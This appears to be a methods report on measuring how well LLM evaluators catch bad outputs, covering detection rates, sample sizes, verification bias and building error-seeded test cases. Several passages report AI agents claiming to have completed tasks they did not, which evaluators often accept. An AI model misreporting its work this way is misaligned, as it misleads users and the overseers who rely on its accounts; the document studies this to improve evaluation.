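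| Evaluator | *d*, all runs | *f*, all runs | *d*, hard runs | *f*, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.9% | 8.9% | 69.7% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 8.2% | 67.7% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 9.8% | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 3.2% | 17.2% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 46.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The strongest models caught almost nine failures in ten. On runs that the researchers picked for their difficulty, these models missed about three in ten failures and rejected a similar share of successes. Those figures don't predict performance on everyday work, but they show which failures remain hard to catch. Many are runs in which the agent says it has finished a task when it hasn't. Accepting an incomplete task was every evaluator's most common mistake and made up two-thirds of all their errors.

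Mathematics shows a similar gap between older and newer models. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had experts check 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, step by step. The solutions came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and one wrong step made a whole solution wrong. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on whole solutions, while GPT-4.1, which was also one of the evaluators of student feedback, had 58.9%. The paper also gives the harmonic mean of each model's two accuracy rates, and from the two averages one can recover the rates themselves. GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and rejected only about 20% of the flawed ones, almost the same profile as the typical evaluator in the feedback study. (Newer evaluators also do well on errors that researchers insert on purpose. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median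 2026 model reacted to 93% of inserted fallacies.)

A newer model does not always make a better evaluator. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) replaced the models in two existing web-agent evaluators, WebVoyager and WebJudge, with GPT-5.2. They compared these evaluators with their own, the Universal Verifier, on two sets of human-labelled runs.

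| Evaluator and model | 140 runs, *d* / *f* | *J* | 106 runs, *d* / *f* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 55% / 24% | 0.31 | 40% / 12% | 0.28 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 90% / 44% | 0.46 | 72% / 18% | 0.54 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 78% / 33% | 0.45 | 60% / 12% | 0.48 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 93% / 57% | 0.36 | 74% / 29% | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 99% / 32% | 0.67 | 92% / 31% | 0.61 |

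The new model raised the detection rate in every case, but also the false alarm rate. WebJudge's false alarm rate rose by more than its detection rate, so *J* fell on both sets. The upgraded WebJudge was stricter but slightly worse at separating good runs from bad. The Universal Verifier uses the same model with a different procedure. It writes specific criteria for each task before looking at the run, finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion, and checks separately for side effects the user didn't ask for. The 106 runs are the fairer test of this design because the researchers used the other 140 during development.

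### Why bad outputs get through

Of the explanations tested directly, the best supported is that some errors take more skill to find. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and checked one another's solutions. Models that were better at solving the problems were generally better at checking the answers, although the relationship was weak on the easiest problems. The same evaluators caught fewer errors when a stronger model had made them. Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on error detection, but false alarms were more common on hard problems.

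The evaluators in that experiment were mostly open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the labels came from answer keys rather than experts. If the pattern holds more widely, then as a developer's system improves, its failures become rarer and the remaining ones are harder for the evaluator to detect. A detection rate measured on an older system's failures would then overestimate the rate for the new one.

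The comparison by Rosset and colleagues is good evidence that the evaluator's design also matters, because all three designs used GPT-5.2. The designs differ in several ways, so the comparison can't establish how much each difference contributed. Examples in the prompt can also make a difference. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), which tests evaluators on edited charts, reports that four worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's detection rate from 64.0% to 84.3% and GPT-5.2's from 69.6% to 82.5%. Three weaker models gained less than five points or nothing. Because these are only detection rates, some of the gain may reflect greater strictness.

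Evaluators may accept bad outputs because they are plausibly worded, a popular explanation with less direct support. Ajmal M. and colleagues suggest that fluent, well-organised answers win approval despite clinical mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) makes a similar argument about code, citing a program that the evaluator scored 4 out of 5 and a human expert scored 2. It attributes such overly high evaluator scores to tidy structure and descriptive comments. Both accounts fit the cases, but neither study took the same faulty output and varied only its style.

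Sun and colleagues came closer to a test by changing what the evaluators received. Different selections of screenshots moved average accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the text record of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered it by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of the verdicts, compared with 6 to 9% when the same evaluator ran again. The researchers conclude that evaluators depend on the agent's own account and so believe its false claims of success. The results support the dependence well, but the belief in false claims, though plausible, doesn't follow from it. Accuracy fell without the text, so the text was useful on the whole. A direct test would remove only the closing claim from failed runs and check whether evaluators rejected more of them.

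Incomplete rubrics may also lead evaluators to accept bad outputs. For the ordering agent, half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers had found across all batches belonged to categories missing from the rubric, such as keeping track of the cart. It is clear from the logs that these gaps caused mislabelling. That a fuller rubric would increase detection is still a prediction, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to help little with faults that only show up across several turns of a conversation.

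Different models often make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one evaluator made on medical answers. Three other evaluators repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. On the computer tasks, a vote among the top three models was only about a point more accurate than the best one alone. Agreement among several evaluators is therefore much weaker evidence of quality than the same number of independent votes would be.

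### Using these rates for another system

These studies cover only a few tasks, and their rates differ greatly. GPT-4o caught 69% of failed runs in one collection of computer tasks and 40% in another, where the prompt and agents also differed. The low rates for student feedback and rare diagnoses come from models that developers have largely replaced, so they are poor estimates for current models.

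The published detection rates cover only the failures that people found, so they may also be too high if evaluators tend to overlook the same failures as people do. When two reviewers independently read 80 conversations with the ordering agent, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. On the web tasks, annotators who read the Universal Verifier's reasoning changed 16.6% of their judgements, nearly always from success to failure.

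Published rates vary too widely for a developer to assume that one of them applies to their own evaluator. Of the ten bad outputs in the running example, an evaluator would catch about two at the rates typical of the feedback study and about nine at Claude Opus 4.8's rate on the full set of computer tasks.

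## How many real failures are needed, and how can they be found?

Developers have to measure the detection rate on failures of their own system, and a handful of failures leaves it very uncertain.

### What ten failures can show

B rejected 6 of the 10 bad outputs, so the exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate, *d*, runs from about 26% to 88%. Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method gives this range of true rates compatible with the result. If *d* were 26%, B would catch six or more of ten failures only 2.5% of the time, and if *d* were 88%, it would catch six or fewer equally rarely.

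Even 26% is well above B's false alarm rate, whose interval ends below 10%, so B flags failures more often than non-failures. But the developer can't tell whether B misses one in eight failures or three in four.

Catching every failure in a small sample also leaves a lot of doubt. An evaluator that detects 74% of failures would catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). After ten detections out of ten, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the detection rate is therefore about 74%, so the evaluator may still miss about one failure in four.

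The standard interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable on samples this small. For ten out of ten, it runs from 100% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on pass-or-fail data. With 15 results, an interval based on the t-distribution contained the true value only 72% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it 96% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Wilson intervals are somewhat narrower than exact ones, and for B the Wilson interval is 31% to 83%. The interval of 61% to 100% for the six unsafe answers in Afrasyab's harder sample matches the Wilson formula, and the exact interval would start at 54%.

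### The zero-miss rule

Suppose a developer wants to show that *d* is above 95%. An evaluator with *d* = 0.95 catches *n* independent failures without a miss with probability 0.95ⁿ. For a perfect score to be convincing, that probability should be at most 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The developer therefore needs 59 failures, and the evaluator must catch all of them. For high detection rates, the formula gives roughly 3 ÷ (1 − *d*), which doctors know as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that after *n* operations without a given complication, its true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. They recommend using this rule when *n* is above 30.

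Most of the work is finding the failures. If 5% of outputs are bad, experts must label about 59 ÷ 0.05 = 1,180 randomly chosen outputs to find 59 failures.

| To show that *d* is above | Failures needed, with no misses | Random labels if 5% of outputs are bad | Random labels if 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 280 | 1,400 |
| 90% | 29 | 580 | 2,900 |
| 95% | 59 | 1,180 | 5,900 |
| 99% | 299 | 5,980 | 29,900 |

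These label counts are averages. For a 95% chance of finding at least 59 failures at a 5% failure rate, the developer would need about 1,440 labels.

Good evaluators often fail this test: one with a true detection rate of 98% has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 failures. A developer can allow for one miss by collecting 93 failures, or two by collecting 124, but must choose the number in advance. Someone who keeps adding failures until the evaluator passes will eventually accept a bad one. If the aim is only to estimate a middling detection rate, about 100 failures give a margin of error of plus or minus 10 percentage points.

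Some published sample sizes leave out the work of finding failures. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten labelled outputs of each class before deciding how to divide the remaining labels. At a 5% failure rate, finding ten failures takes about 200 labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) examines when calibrating an evaluator takes fewer human labels than grading a sample of outputs directly. On a large multiple-choice test, using the evaluator saved labels in only 6 of 56 evaluator-system pairings, and that calculation excluded the work of screening outputs to find wrong answers.

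All these figures assume that the failures are independent. If a chatbot gives the same wrong dose in answer to five versions of one question, an evaluator will probably catch all five errors or miss all five. Survey statisticians estimate the loss of information with the formula

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *m* is the size of each group of related items and *ρ* is the correlation within groups. Sixty failures in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth only 60 ÷ 3 = 20 independent ones. A perfect score on them supports a detection rate above 86%, not 95%. Small samples rarely give a good estimate of *ρ*, so the cautious choice is to count one failure per question or per underlying fault.

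### Where to look for failures

At a 5% failure rate, random sampling requires an average of 20 expert labels to find one failure, so developers look in places where failures are more common. Each place has its own mix of failures, so the evaluator's detection rate there may not apply to the system's ordinary failures. Developers can also create failures on purpose, but those may differ from real ones.

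Older or weaker systems can supply real failures, but Zhou and colleagues found that errors from such systems tend to be easier to catch. An older system may also lack the kinds of failure that the new one introduced.

Difficult inputs produce failures from the current system. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested three small models on variations of school mathematics problems and found that their failures followed systematic patterns rather than being spread evenly, so a targeted search is worthwhile. The failure set in *CLExEval*, for instance, came from rare diseases with some clues removed. However, an evaluator's own error rates may change with difficulty. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore groups outputs by the evaluator's confidence, estimates its error rates separately for each group, and weights each group by its size. Another option is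 to review outputs on which the system reports low confidence, but Choi and colleagues warn that this can underrepresent the errors it makes confidently.

Incident logs and user complaints contain failures that mattered to someone, but they are far from complete. At Pinterest, the estimated share of views that went to forbidden content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because users don't report forbidden content they were looking for (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). A chatbot's users can complain only about what they notice, and a patient may notice a rude answer but not a wrong dose. If the evaluator already blocks outputs before release, the complaints will be almost entirely about failures it missed, so its detection rate on them will be close to zero.

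Developers can also send experts the outputs on which several evaluators disagree. In the student feedback data from Jain and colleagues, all fourteen evaluators unanimously accepted about 58% of the valid comments and 26% of the invalid ones, and unanimously rejected 2% of the invalid ones. By a rough estimate from these data, experts reviewing only the disagreements would read about 44% of all comments, and roughly 12% of those would be invalid, compared with 7.6% overall. That gain is modest, and experts would never see the invalid comments that every evaluator missed. Because the disagreements include only 72% of the invalid comments, an evaluator that catches 25% of all invalid comments would appear to catch (25 − 2) ÷ 72 = 32%.

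A developer who combines these sources should record where each failure came from and report the detection rate for each source separately, because a pooled rate depends on how many failures came from each source.

### Verification bias

The easiest way to find failures is to review the outputs that the evaluator rejects. In the running example, 6 of B's 16 rejections are truly bad, so an expert who reads only the rejections finds one failure for every two or three outputs. But this review can't find the failures that B missed, so B's detection rate among the reviewed outputs is 100% by construction.

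Medical researchers call this verification bias. Patients who test positive usually get a definitive examination such as a biopsy, while those who test negative usually don't. The test then appears to miss few cases of disease, because few of the missed cases are ever confirmed. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983, in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 had verification bias that their authors didn't recognise, and another that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

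Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, explain the correction with a hypothetical cancer scan of 500 people. The scan was abnormal for 100 people, 75 of whom had a biopsy, which found cancer in 50. It was normal for the other 400, 40 of whom had a biopsy, which found cancer in 5. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans had biopsies, compared with only a tenth of those with normal scans. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans, so the scan found about 57% of all cancers.

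The same correction works for an evaluator. Experts review a random sample of the rejected outputs and a random sample of the accepted ones, and the developer weights each reviewed output by the inverse of its probability of selection:

*d* = (detections ÷ *p*ᵣ) ÷ (detections ÷ *p*ᵣ + misses ÷ *p*ₐ)

Here *p*ᵣ is the share of rejected outputs that experts review, and *p*ₐ is the share of accepted ones. The method requires random selection within each group. Developers can guarantee this, but doctors can't easily do so, since a patient with a normal scan may have a biopsy because of other symptoms. When a developer selects outputs at random, the selection probabilities are known by design, as Kim (2026) points out in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*.

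Reviewing only the accepted outputs misses wrong rejections. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), an evaluator decided whether reported security flaws matched known ones. The researchers checked every match it accepted and found one wrong acceptance. They found two wrong rejections only because they had also given annotators a random sample of 50 findings.

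### A worked example

Suppose evaluator B grades 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are bad. At its rates from the running example, it rejects 300 of the bad outputs and 500 of the good ones, for a total of 800. The developer doesn't know how many of those 800 are bad, and asks experts to review half of the rejected outputs and one in twenty of the accepted ones. On average, the experts would find the following.

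| | Rejected by B | Accepted by B |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 800 | 9,200 |
| Reviewed by experts | 400 | 460 |
| Reviewed and unacceptable | 150 | 10 |
| Reviewed and acceptable | 250 | 450 |
| Weight | 2 | 20 |
| Estimated unacceptable | 300 | 200 |
| Estimated acceptable | 500 | 9,000 |

Without weights, the detection rate would be 150 ÷ 160 = 94% and the false alarm rate 250 ÷ 700 = 36%. Both are far too high. With weights, *d* = 300 ÷ 500 = 60% and *f* = 500 ÷ 9,500 = 5.3%, which are B's true rates.

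The experts have found 160 failures, but the estimate of *d* is much less precise than you would expect from that many, because it depends mainly on the ten misses, each of which stands for 20. A few more or fewer misses by chance would have changed the estimate a lot, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 45% to 76%. A simple random sample of 860 outputs would contain only about 43 failures and give an interval of about the same width. The extra failures are still useful for studying what goes wrong and for checking how often a rejection is justified.

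With the same budget, reviewing fewer rejected outputs (about 140) and more accepted ones (about 720) reduces the standard error of *d* from about 7 points to 6.

Random sampling of the unflagged cases has been tested on real medical records. <br>

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, studied an algorithm that searches health records for recurrent breast cancer. Reviewers had read the records of all 2,503 patients in one group, so the researchers knew the algorithm's true detection rate was 63%. They then imitated a smaller study 500 times, each time using every flagged patient and a random 125 of the others. The weighted estimates averaged 66%, but 95% of them fell between 45% and 87%. In their simulations, leaving out the weights made the estimated detection rate 13 points too high on average.

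The correction is least stable when the reviewers find very few misses. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied people with normal scans would raise the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and so reported a corrected rate of 100%. Finding a single missed case would have lowered that rate to 70%.

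When the sample contains no misses, the developer can use an exact formula from Tang and colleagues to calculate how many might remain outside it. If the experts had found no misses among the 460 accepted outputs, there could still be up to 71 among all 9,200. With an estimated 300 detections, *d* could then be as low as 300 ÷ 371, or 81%.

Reviewers can use a risk score from another model to focus on accepted outputs that are more likely to be bad. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues select riskier and more widely viewed content with higher probability, give everything else some chance of selection, and weight each selected item by the inverse of its selection probability. The gain depends on how well the score predicts which accepted outputs are bad. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, a strongly predictive score narrowed the intervals by only about 4%, and using a score brought no consistent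 improvement on the cancer records.

### The validation sample in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*

Some researchers deliberately select more of the rare verdicts for expert review, so that they have enough of each to study. This weighting also changes what agreement figures mean. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) omits accuracy because, on such a sample, it would mostly reflect the sampling choices.

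In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to choose the better of two answers and explain why. An evaluator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then decided whether each explanation identified the actual error in the worse answer. It accepted 622 of 700 explanations and rejected 78. One person labelled a validation sample of 120, which included all 78 rejected explanations but only 42 of the accepted ones.

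| | Evaluator rejects | Evaluator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation is unacceptable | 68 | 0 |
| Explanation is acceptable | 10 | 42 |
| Weight | 1 | 14.8 |

The evaluator agreed with the annotator on 110 of the 120 explanations (91.7%). All ten disagreements were over explanations the evaluator had rejected, which made up 65% of the sample but only 11% of the full set. Li and colleagues reweighted the result to account for this and estimated 98.6% agreement on the full set. Accepting every explanation would have produced about 90% agreement on the full set, but only 43% on the validation sample.

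They also report a "false negative rate" of 12.8% (10 ÷ 78), which is the share of rejections that were wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable explanations that were rejected, which is 19% (10 ÷ 52) in the sample and 1.6% (10 ÷ 632) with weights.

The estimated detection rate is 68 ÷ 68, or 100%, with or without weights, but the sample contains only 42 of the 622 accepted explanations. By the formula from Tang and colleagues, up to 50 of the 622 could be bad, so the true detection rate could be as low as 68 ÷ 118, or 58%. A single miss among the 42 would have lowered the weighted estimate to 82%.

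The annotator could also see the evaluator's verdicts, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes agreement more likely. They conclude that the evaluator errs in one direction, by rejecting good explanations, so their scores understate how many explanations are good. The ten wrong rejections support that, but as many as 50 wrong acceptances could have gone undetected, which would more than offset them.

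## How are controlled negative examples made?

A developer who can't find enough real failures can make controlled negative examples, usually by taking outputs that experts accept and adding one known error to each. At a 5% failure rate, collecting 59 real failures takes about 1,180 expert labels, whereas making 59 negative examples takes 59 edits and someone to check each one. The developer also knows what is wrong with each edited output and where. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, when they deliberately add bugs to a working program to see whether its tests catch them.

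### The procedure

1. Start from an output that experts have accepted.
2. List the failures that would make such an output unacceptable under the rubric.
3. Write an edit rule for each failure, precise enough that two people would make much the same edit.
4. Apply one rule to a copy of the output, and keep the length, tone and format the same.
5. Have someone other than the editor confirm that the result is unacceptable.
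6. Record the type of error, its location and its severity.
7. Keep the original with the edited copy as a matched pair.

The first step, which is easy to neglect, is to check that the original contains no mistakes. If it does, the evaluator may reject both the original and the edited version for a reason unrelated to the edit. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested evaluators of AI agents that work in electronic health records. An agent's run could serve as an original only if it passed the benchmark's own grader and a tougher set of checks on patient identity, laboratory tests and doses. The agents passed the benchmark's grader less than half the time, so Ghafouri filled the gaps with scripted runs, which supplied 32 of the 34 originals that contained medication orders. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, edited a model's real answers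 to medical questions but did not first verify that those answers were free of errors.

The list of failures can come from past incidents or published research. Ghafouri used eight faults, including an order for the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, a skipped laboratory test, and a claim to have placed an order that the agent never placed. Farrow and colleagues collected 13 types of error from the literature on medical language models and revised the list with a panel of clinicians. They then wrote the errors without looking at the rubrics' individual criteria. This is a sensible precaution because a developer who turns each line of a rubric into an error will test only for failures the rubric already mentions, and a rubric can have large gaps, as the ordering agent's did.

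Evaluating both the original and the version with an added error shows whether the error changed the verdict. Without the originals, an evaluator that rejects everything would appear to detect every error.

### A patient leaflet with three errors

Suppose a model writes leaflets for patients, and pharmacists have accepted one about the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen). The leaflet gives the adult dose as one or two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day, with no more than 8 tablets in 24 hours. The developer makes three copies with one error in each.

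| Error | Original | Edited copy | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed dose | "up to four times a day"; "no more than 8 tablets in 24 hours" | "up to six times a day"; "no more than 12 tablets in 24 hours" | High: an overdose can damage the liver |
| Omitted warning | "Do not take it with other medicines containing paracetamol." | "You can take it on an empty stomach or with food." | High: patients may double their dose by accident |
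| Overstated benefit | "It can ease most mild headaches." | "It will stop almost any headache." | Moderate: patients may delay seeking help |

The dose error changes two numbers because changing only the daily limit would make the leaflet contradict itself, since two tablets four times a day makes 8. An evaluator could then catch the mistake without knowing what a safe dose is. Ghafouri dealt with the same problem in the health records by also changing the edited dose in the agent's final answer when it appeared there.

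A true, harmless sentence of similar length replaces the omitted warning. Otherwise the edited leaflets would be shorter than the originals, and an evaluator that just gives longer texts higher scores would seem to detect omissions.

A pharmacist who didn't write the errors then reads the three copies, preferably unlabelled and mixed with unedited leaflets. The copy with the overdose should be easy to judge. The copy without the warning might still be acceptable if another part of the leaflet gives the same advice, and pharmacists may disagree about how optimistic a leaflet can be.

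A developer who records the severity of each fault can report dangerous misses separately from minor ones. Ghafouri used rules based on standard categories of medication error to assign four levels of potential harm. A tenfold overdose went into the highest level and a tenfold underdose into the one below. No clinician reviewed these levels, and only 12 of the 416 faulty runs were in the highest. The lowest level covers departures from procedure with no plausible effect on a patient, so the developer has to specify in the rubric whether they make a run unacceptable.

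Knowing where the error is helps check whether an evaluator rejected an output for the right reason. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) asked human participants to find and classify the error in faulty pieces of step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had prepared 42 of these pieces and verified by hand that each had exactly one intended error.

### Rules, models, experts and whole outputs

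Developers can make the errors in several ways, which differ in cost, realism and how sure one can be of the label.

| Method | Cost | Realism | Certainty of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based edits | Very low once the rule exists | Limited to errors that a rule can express | High if the rule guarantees a fault, otherwise moderate |
| LLM-written edits | Low, plus the cost of review | Fluent and varied | Moderate until someone checks |
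| Expert-written errors | High | Plausible to an expert, but perhaps unlike a model's own errors | High |
| Whole outputs generated to fail | Low to generate, high to label | Closest to a system's normal writing | Low until someone checks |

A rule-based edit changes only its target. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) used such edits to test whether models notice when a real court case doesn't support the claim it is cited for. The easiest errors replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document. Harder ones used another case cited in the same document, and the hardest changed only the page number, so the citation led to the right case but the wrong passage. Fourteen model configurations caught 93 to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37 to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83% in legal briefs. A developer who tested only with unrelated cases would greatly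 overestimate how well the evaluator catches errors.

Verma first tried having a language model write the errors, but it often altered text belonging to other citations or introduced unrelated defects. Models are still useful for writing errors that are hard to produce with a rule, such as unjustified confidence. For *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write errors in 22 categories, then checked every edit by hand. The model sometimes made a different error from the one requested, made it in the wrong style, or explained it correctly but failed to put it in the text. The reviewers sorted the edits into valid, invalid and harmless, and kept harmless ones to test whether an evaluator's score stays the same when it should.

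Farrow and colleagues automated more of the checking. Two models first had to agree that a type of error could apply to a given answer, since an answer that mentions no drugs can't contain a wrong dose. A third model then edited the answer to introduce the error, and a program checked that the text had changed only where that model had listed a change. Another model checked that the intended error was present, could plausibly affect a patient's care, and left the answer fluent. The researchers retried a failed edit once before discarding it.

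Experts can write subtle errors, but these aren't necessarily realistic. *BUMP* (2022) is a set of news summaries that people edited to contain one factual error each. The paper reports that these summaries were harder to tell from correct ones than those in existing benchmarks. Summarization models also assigned them lower probability, which suggests that the models would seldom make such errors themselves.

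Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) compared expert-written and LLM-written errors in *Can We Trust the Judges?*. For 20 questions, an expert and an automated pipeline each produced four increasingly wrong versions of a correct answer. Two reviewers compared the 80 pairs without knowing who had written which version, and chose the one that better fitted the intended degree of error. The researchers counted 82.5% of the pairs as ties and concluded that the pipeline was no worse than the expert. But a pair counted as a tie even if only one reviewer considered both versions good. The reviewers agreed that both versions were good for 32 of the 80 pairs, and kappa between them was only 0.113. The study gives modest support for using a model as a cheaper way to write errors. It didn't examine whether either kind of error resembles the mistakes that models make without being asked to.

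Another approach is to make a system fail and keep its whole output. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, falsified the source passages that models used to answer questions. For instance, they changed a reported 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%. A model that relies on the altered passage will write a fluent answer in its own style that the true source contradicts. However, only 437 of the 897 answers simply repeated the planted claim. The rest included refusals, answers that gave both versions, and answers that didn't address the altered fact, so someone still has to read and label the outputs. The method also provides no original that differs from the failure in only one respect.

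### The Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's open-source library of the same name, which automates much of this work. Given a dataset and an evaluator with its rubric, the library generates edited outputs, which a person can accept, edit or reject individually. It then runs the evaluator and reports how often the verdicts match the intended labels.

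The harness makes negative examples mainly through its label-flip test, in which a language model rewrites a response so that the correct verdict reverses. RAND's *Reliability Tests* specifies that the rewrite should contradict the original while keeping its topic, tone and structure, and forbids added disclaimers. A flip can turn a harmless response into a harmful one or the reverse, so accuracy on this test includes both correct rejections and correct acceptances and isn't a detection rate.

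For rubrics with a scale, the harness generates an output for each score level, and a second model checks whether the output reached the intended score. If it didn't, the harness tries again with more randomness. Other tests change only the layout, wording or length, which shouldn't change the evaluator's verdict.

Transcripts of AI agents are harder to edit because a change to one message can make later messages nonsensical. The harness divides the job among several models. A planner reads the transcript and the rubric and lists edits to particular messages. An editor makes the changes in order, while a summarizer keeps track of the altered conversation so that later edits fit with earlier ones. An optional verifier then checks whether the finished transcript violates the rubric. According to RAND's *Agentic Mode Guide*, the same process can also produce transcripts that satisfy the rubric.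 Because one transcript may receive several edits, the developer can't always tell which edits led to a rejection.

Dev and colleagues tried the harness on four benchmarks, using GPT-4o mini to write most of the edits and Gemini 3 Pro to check them. On the three benchmarks without agents, human reviewers left all the edits unchanged. But in the label-flip tests, four evaluators averaged only 50% accuracy on FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse of AI, and 63% on HarmBench, which covers harmful content. The study used about ten items from each benchmark, and a score of five out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 19% to 81%.

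The agent transcripts needed much more human work. The researchers had GPT-4o degrade 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, and people then changed at least one message in 14 of them. When GPT-4o was asked to improve transcripts instead, people changed only 2 of 16. Dev and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to GPT-4o's safety guardrails. This is a problem for safety evaluations because a model trained to avoid harmful content may write violations that are too mild to count.

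After the human corrections, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each detected 14 of the 16 degraded transcripts (87.5%; exact 95% interval 62% to 98%), and Claude Opus 4.5 detected 11 (68.75%; 41% to 89%). This difference of three transcripts is too small to rank the evaluators. Of the 16 improved transcripts, Gemini wrongly rejected four and the other evaluators wrongly rejected one each.

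### Why someone has to confirm the label

Suppose a program changes "no more than 8 tablets" to "no more than 7" in the paracetamol leaflet. The number is wrong, but a patient who follows it will be safe, so an evaluator may be right to accept the leaflet. If nobody has checked the edit, the developer will still have the leaflet labelled as unacceptable and will count the evaluator's acceptance as a miss.

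The effect on the results is easy to calculate. Let *h* be the share of edits that are harmless, and assume that the evaluator rejects harmless edits at its usual false alarm rate *f*. Then

measured detection rate = (1 − *h*) × *d* + *h* × *f* = *d* − *h* × (*d* − *f*)

If a fifth of the edits are harmless, a perfect evaluator will appear to detect only 80% of errors. Evaluator B, with *d* = 60% and *f* = 5.3%, will appear to detect 49%, and Evaluator A, which accepts everything, will still detect none. The loss is proportional to Youden's *J*, so harmless edits lower the measured rate most for the most discriminative evaluators, making good and bad evaluators look more alike. Clumsy edits may make the measured rate too high, because a second mistake or a broken sentence makes the output easier to reject.

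Farrow and colleagues asked 12 reviewers, most of them doctors and medical students, to examine 117 edited answers that had passed the automated checks. Two reviewers examined each answer. In 80.3% of the reviews, the reviewer judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care, so it is realistic to expect about a fifth of reviews not to find such an effect. The two reviewers agreed on 81 of the 117 answers (69.2%). They disagreed most about invented evidence, overconfidence, unsupported extra diagnoses and needlessly urgent advice, and agreement was 84% on the other types. An answer that cites a nonexistent study may still be unacceptable even if the treatment it recommends is correct, so reviewers need to apply the whole rubric, not only consider the likely harm.

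For the legal citations, Verma asked three analysts with litigation experience to label 23 citations from each dataset, some edited and some original, without seeing the intended labels. Their agreement with those labels averaged 88% on court opinions and 84% on briefs, although one analyst agreed on only about 70% of the citations from briefs. All three analysts labelled ten of the citations in each dataset. They were unanimous on eight of the ten from briefs, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was −0.07. Verma attributes this to class imbalance and relies on Gwet's AC1, which was 0.85.

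With eight of the ten citations unanimous, kappa can be −0.07 only if the analysts gave all eight the same label and one analyst dissented from that label on each of the other two, so 28 of the 30 ratings were identical. The low kappa therefore doesn't suggest that the analysts were careless, but ten citations with almost no variety can't show that they could tell good citations from bad ones. The court opinions provide better evidence, with 90% unanimity and a kappa of 0.86.

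Verma acknowledges that some altered citations may still support the claim by chance, and that a model's acceptance of one is then counted as an error. This probably explains only a small part of the misses. GPT-5 caught 55.5% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and if 12% of those edits were harmless, its true detection rate would be about 61%. Many of the passages also quote the cited case word for word, which allows a direct check. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for one of these passages, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time.

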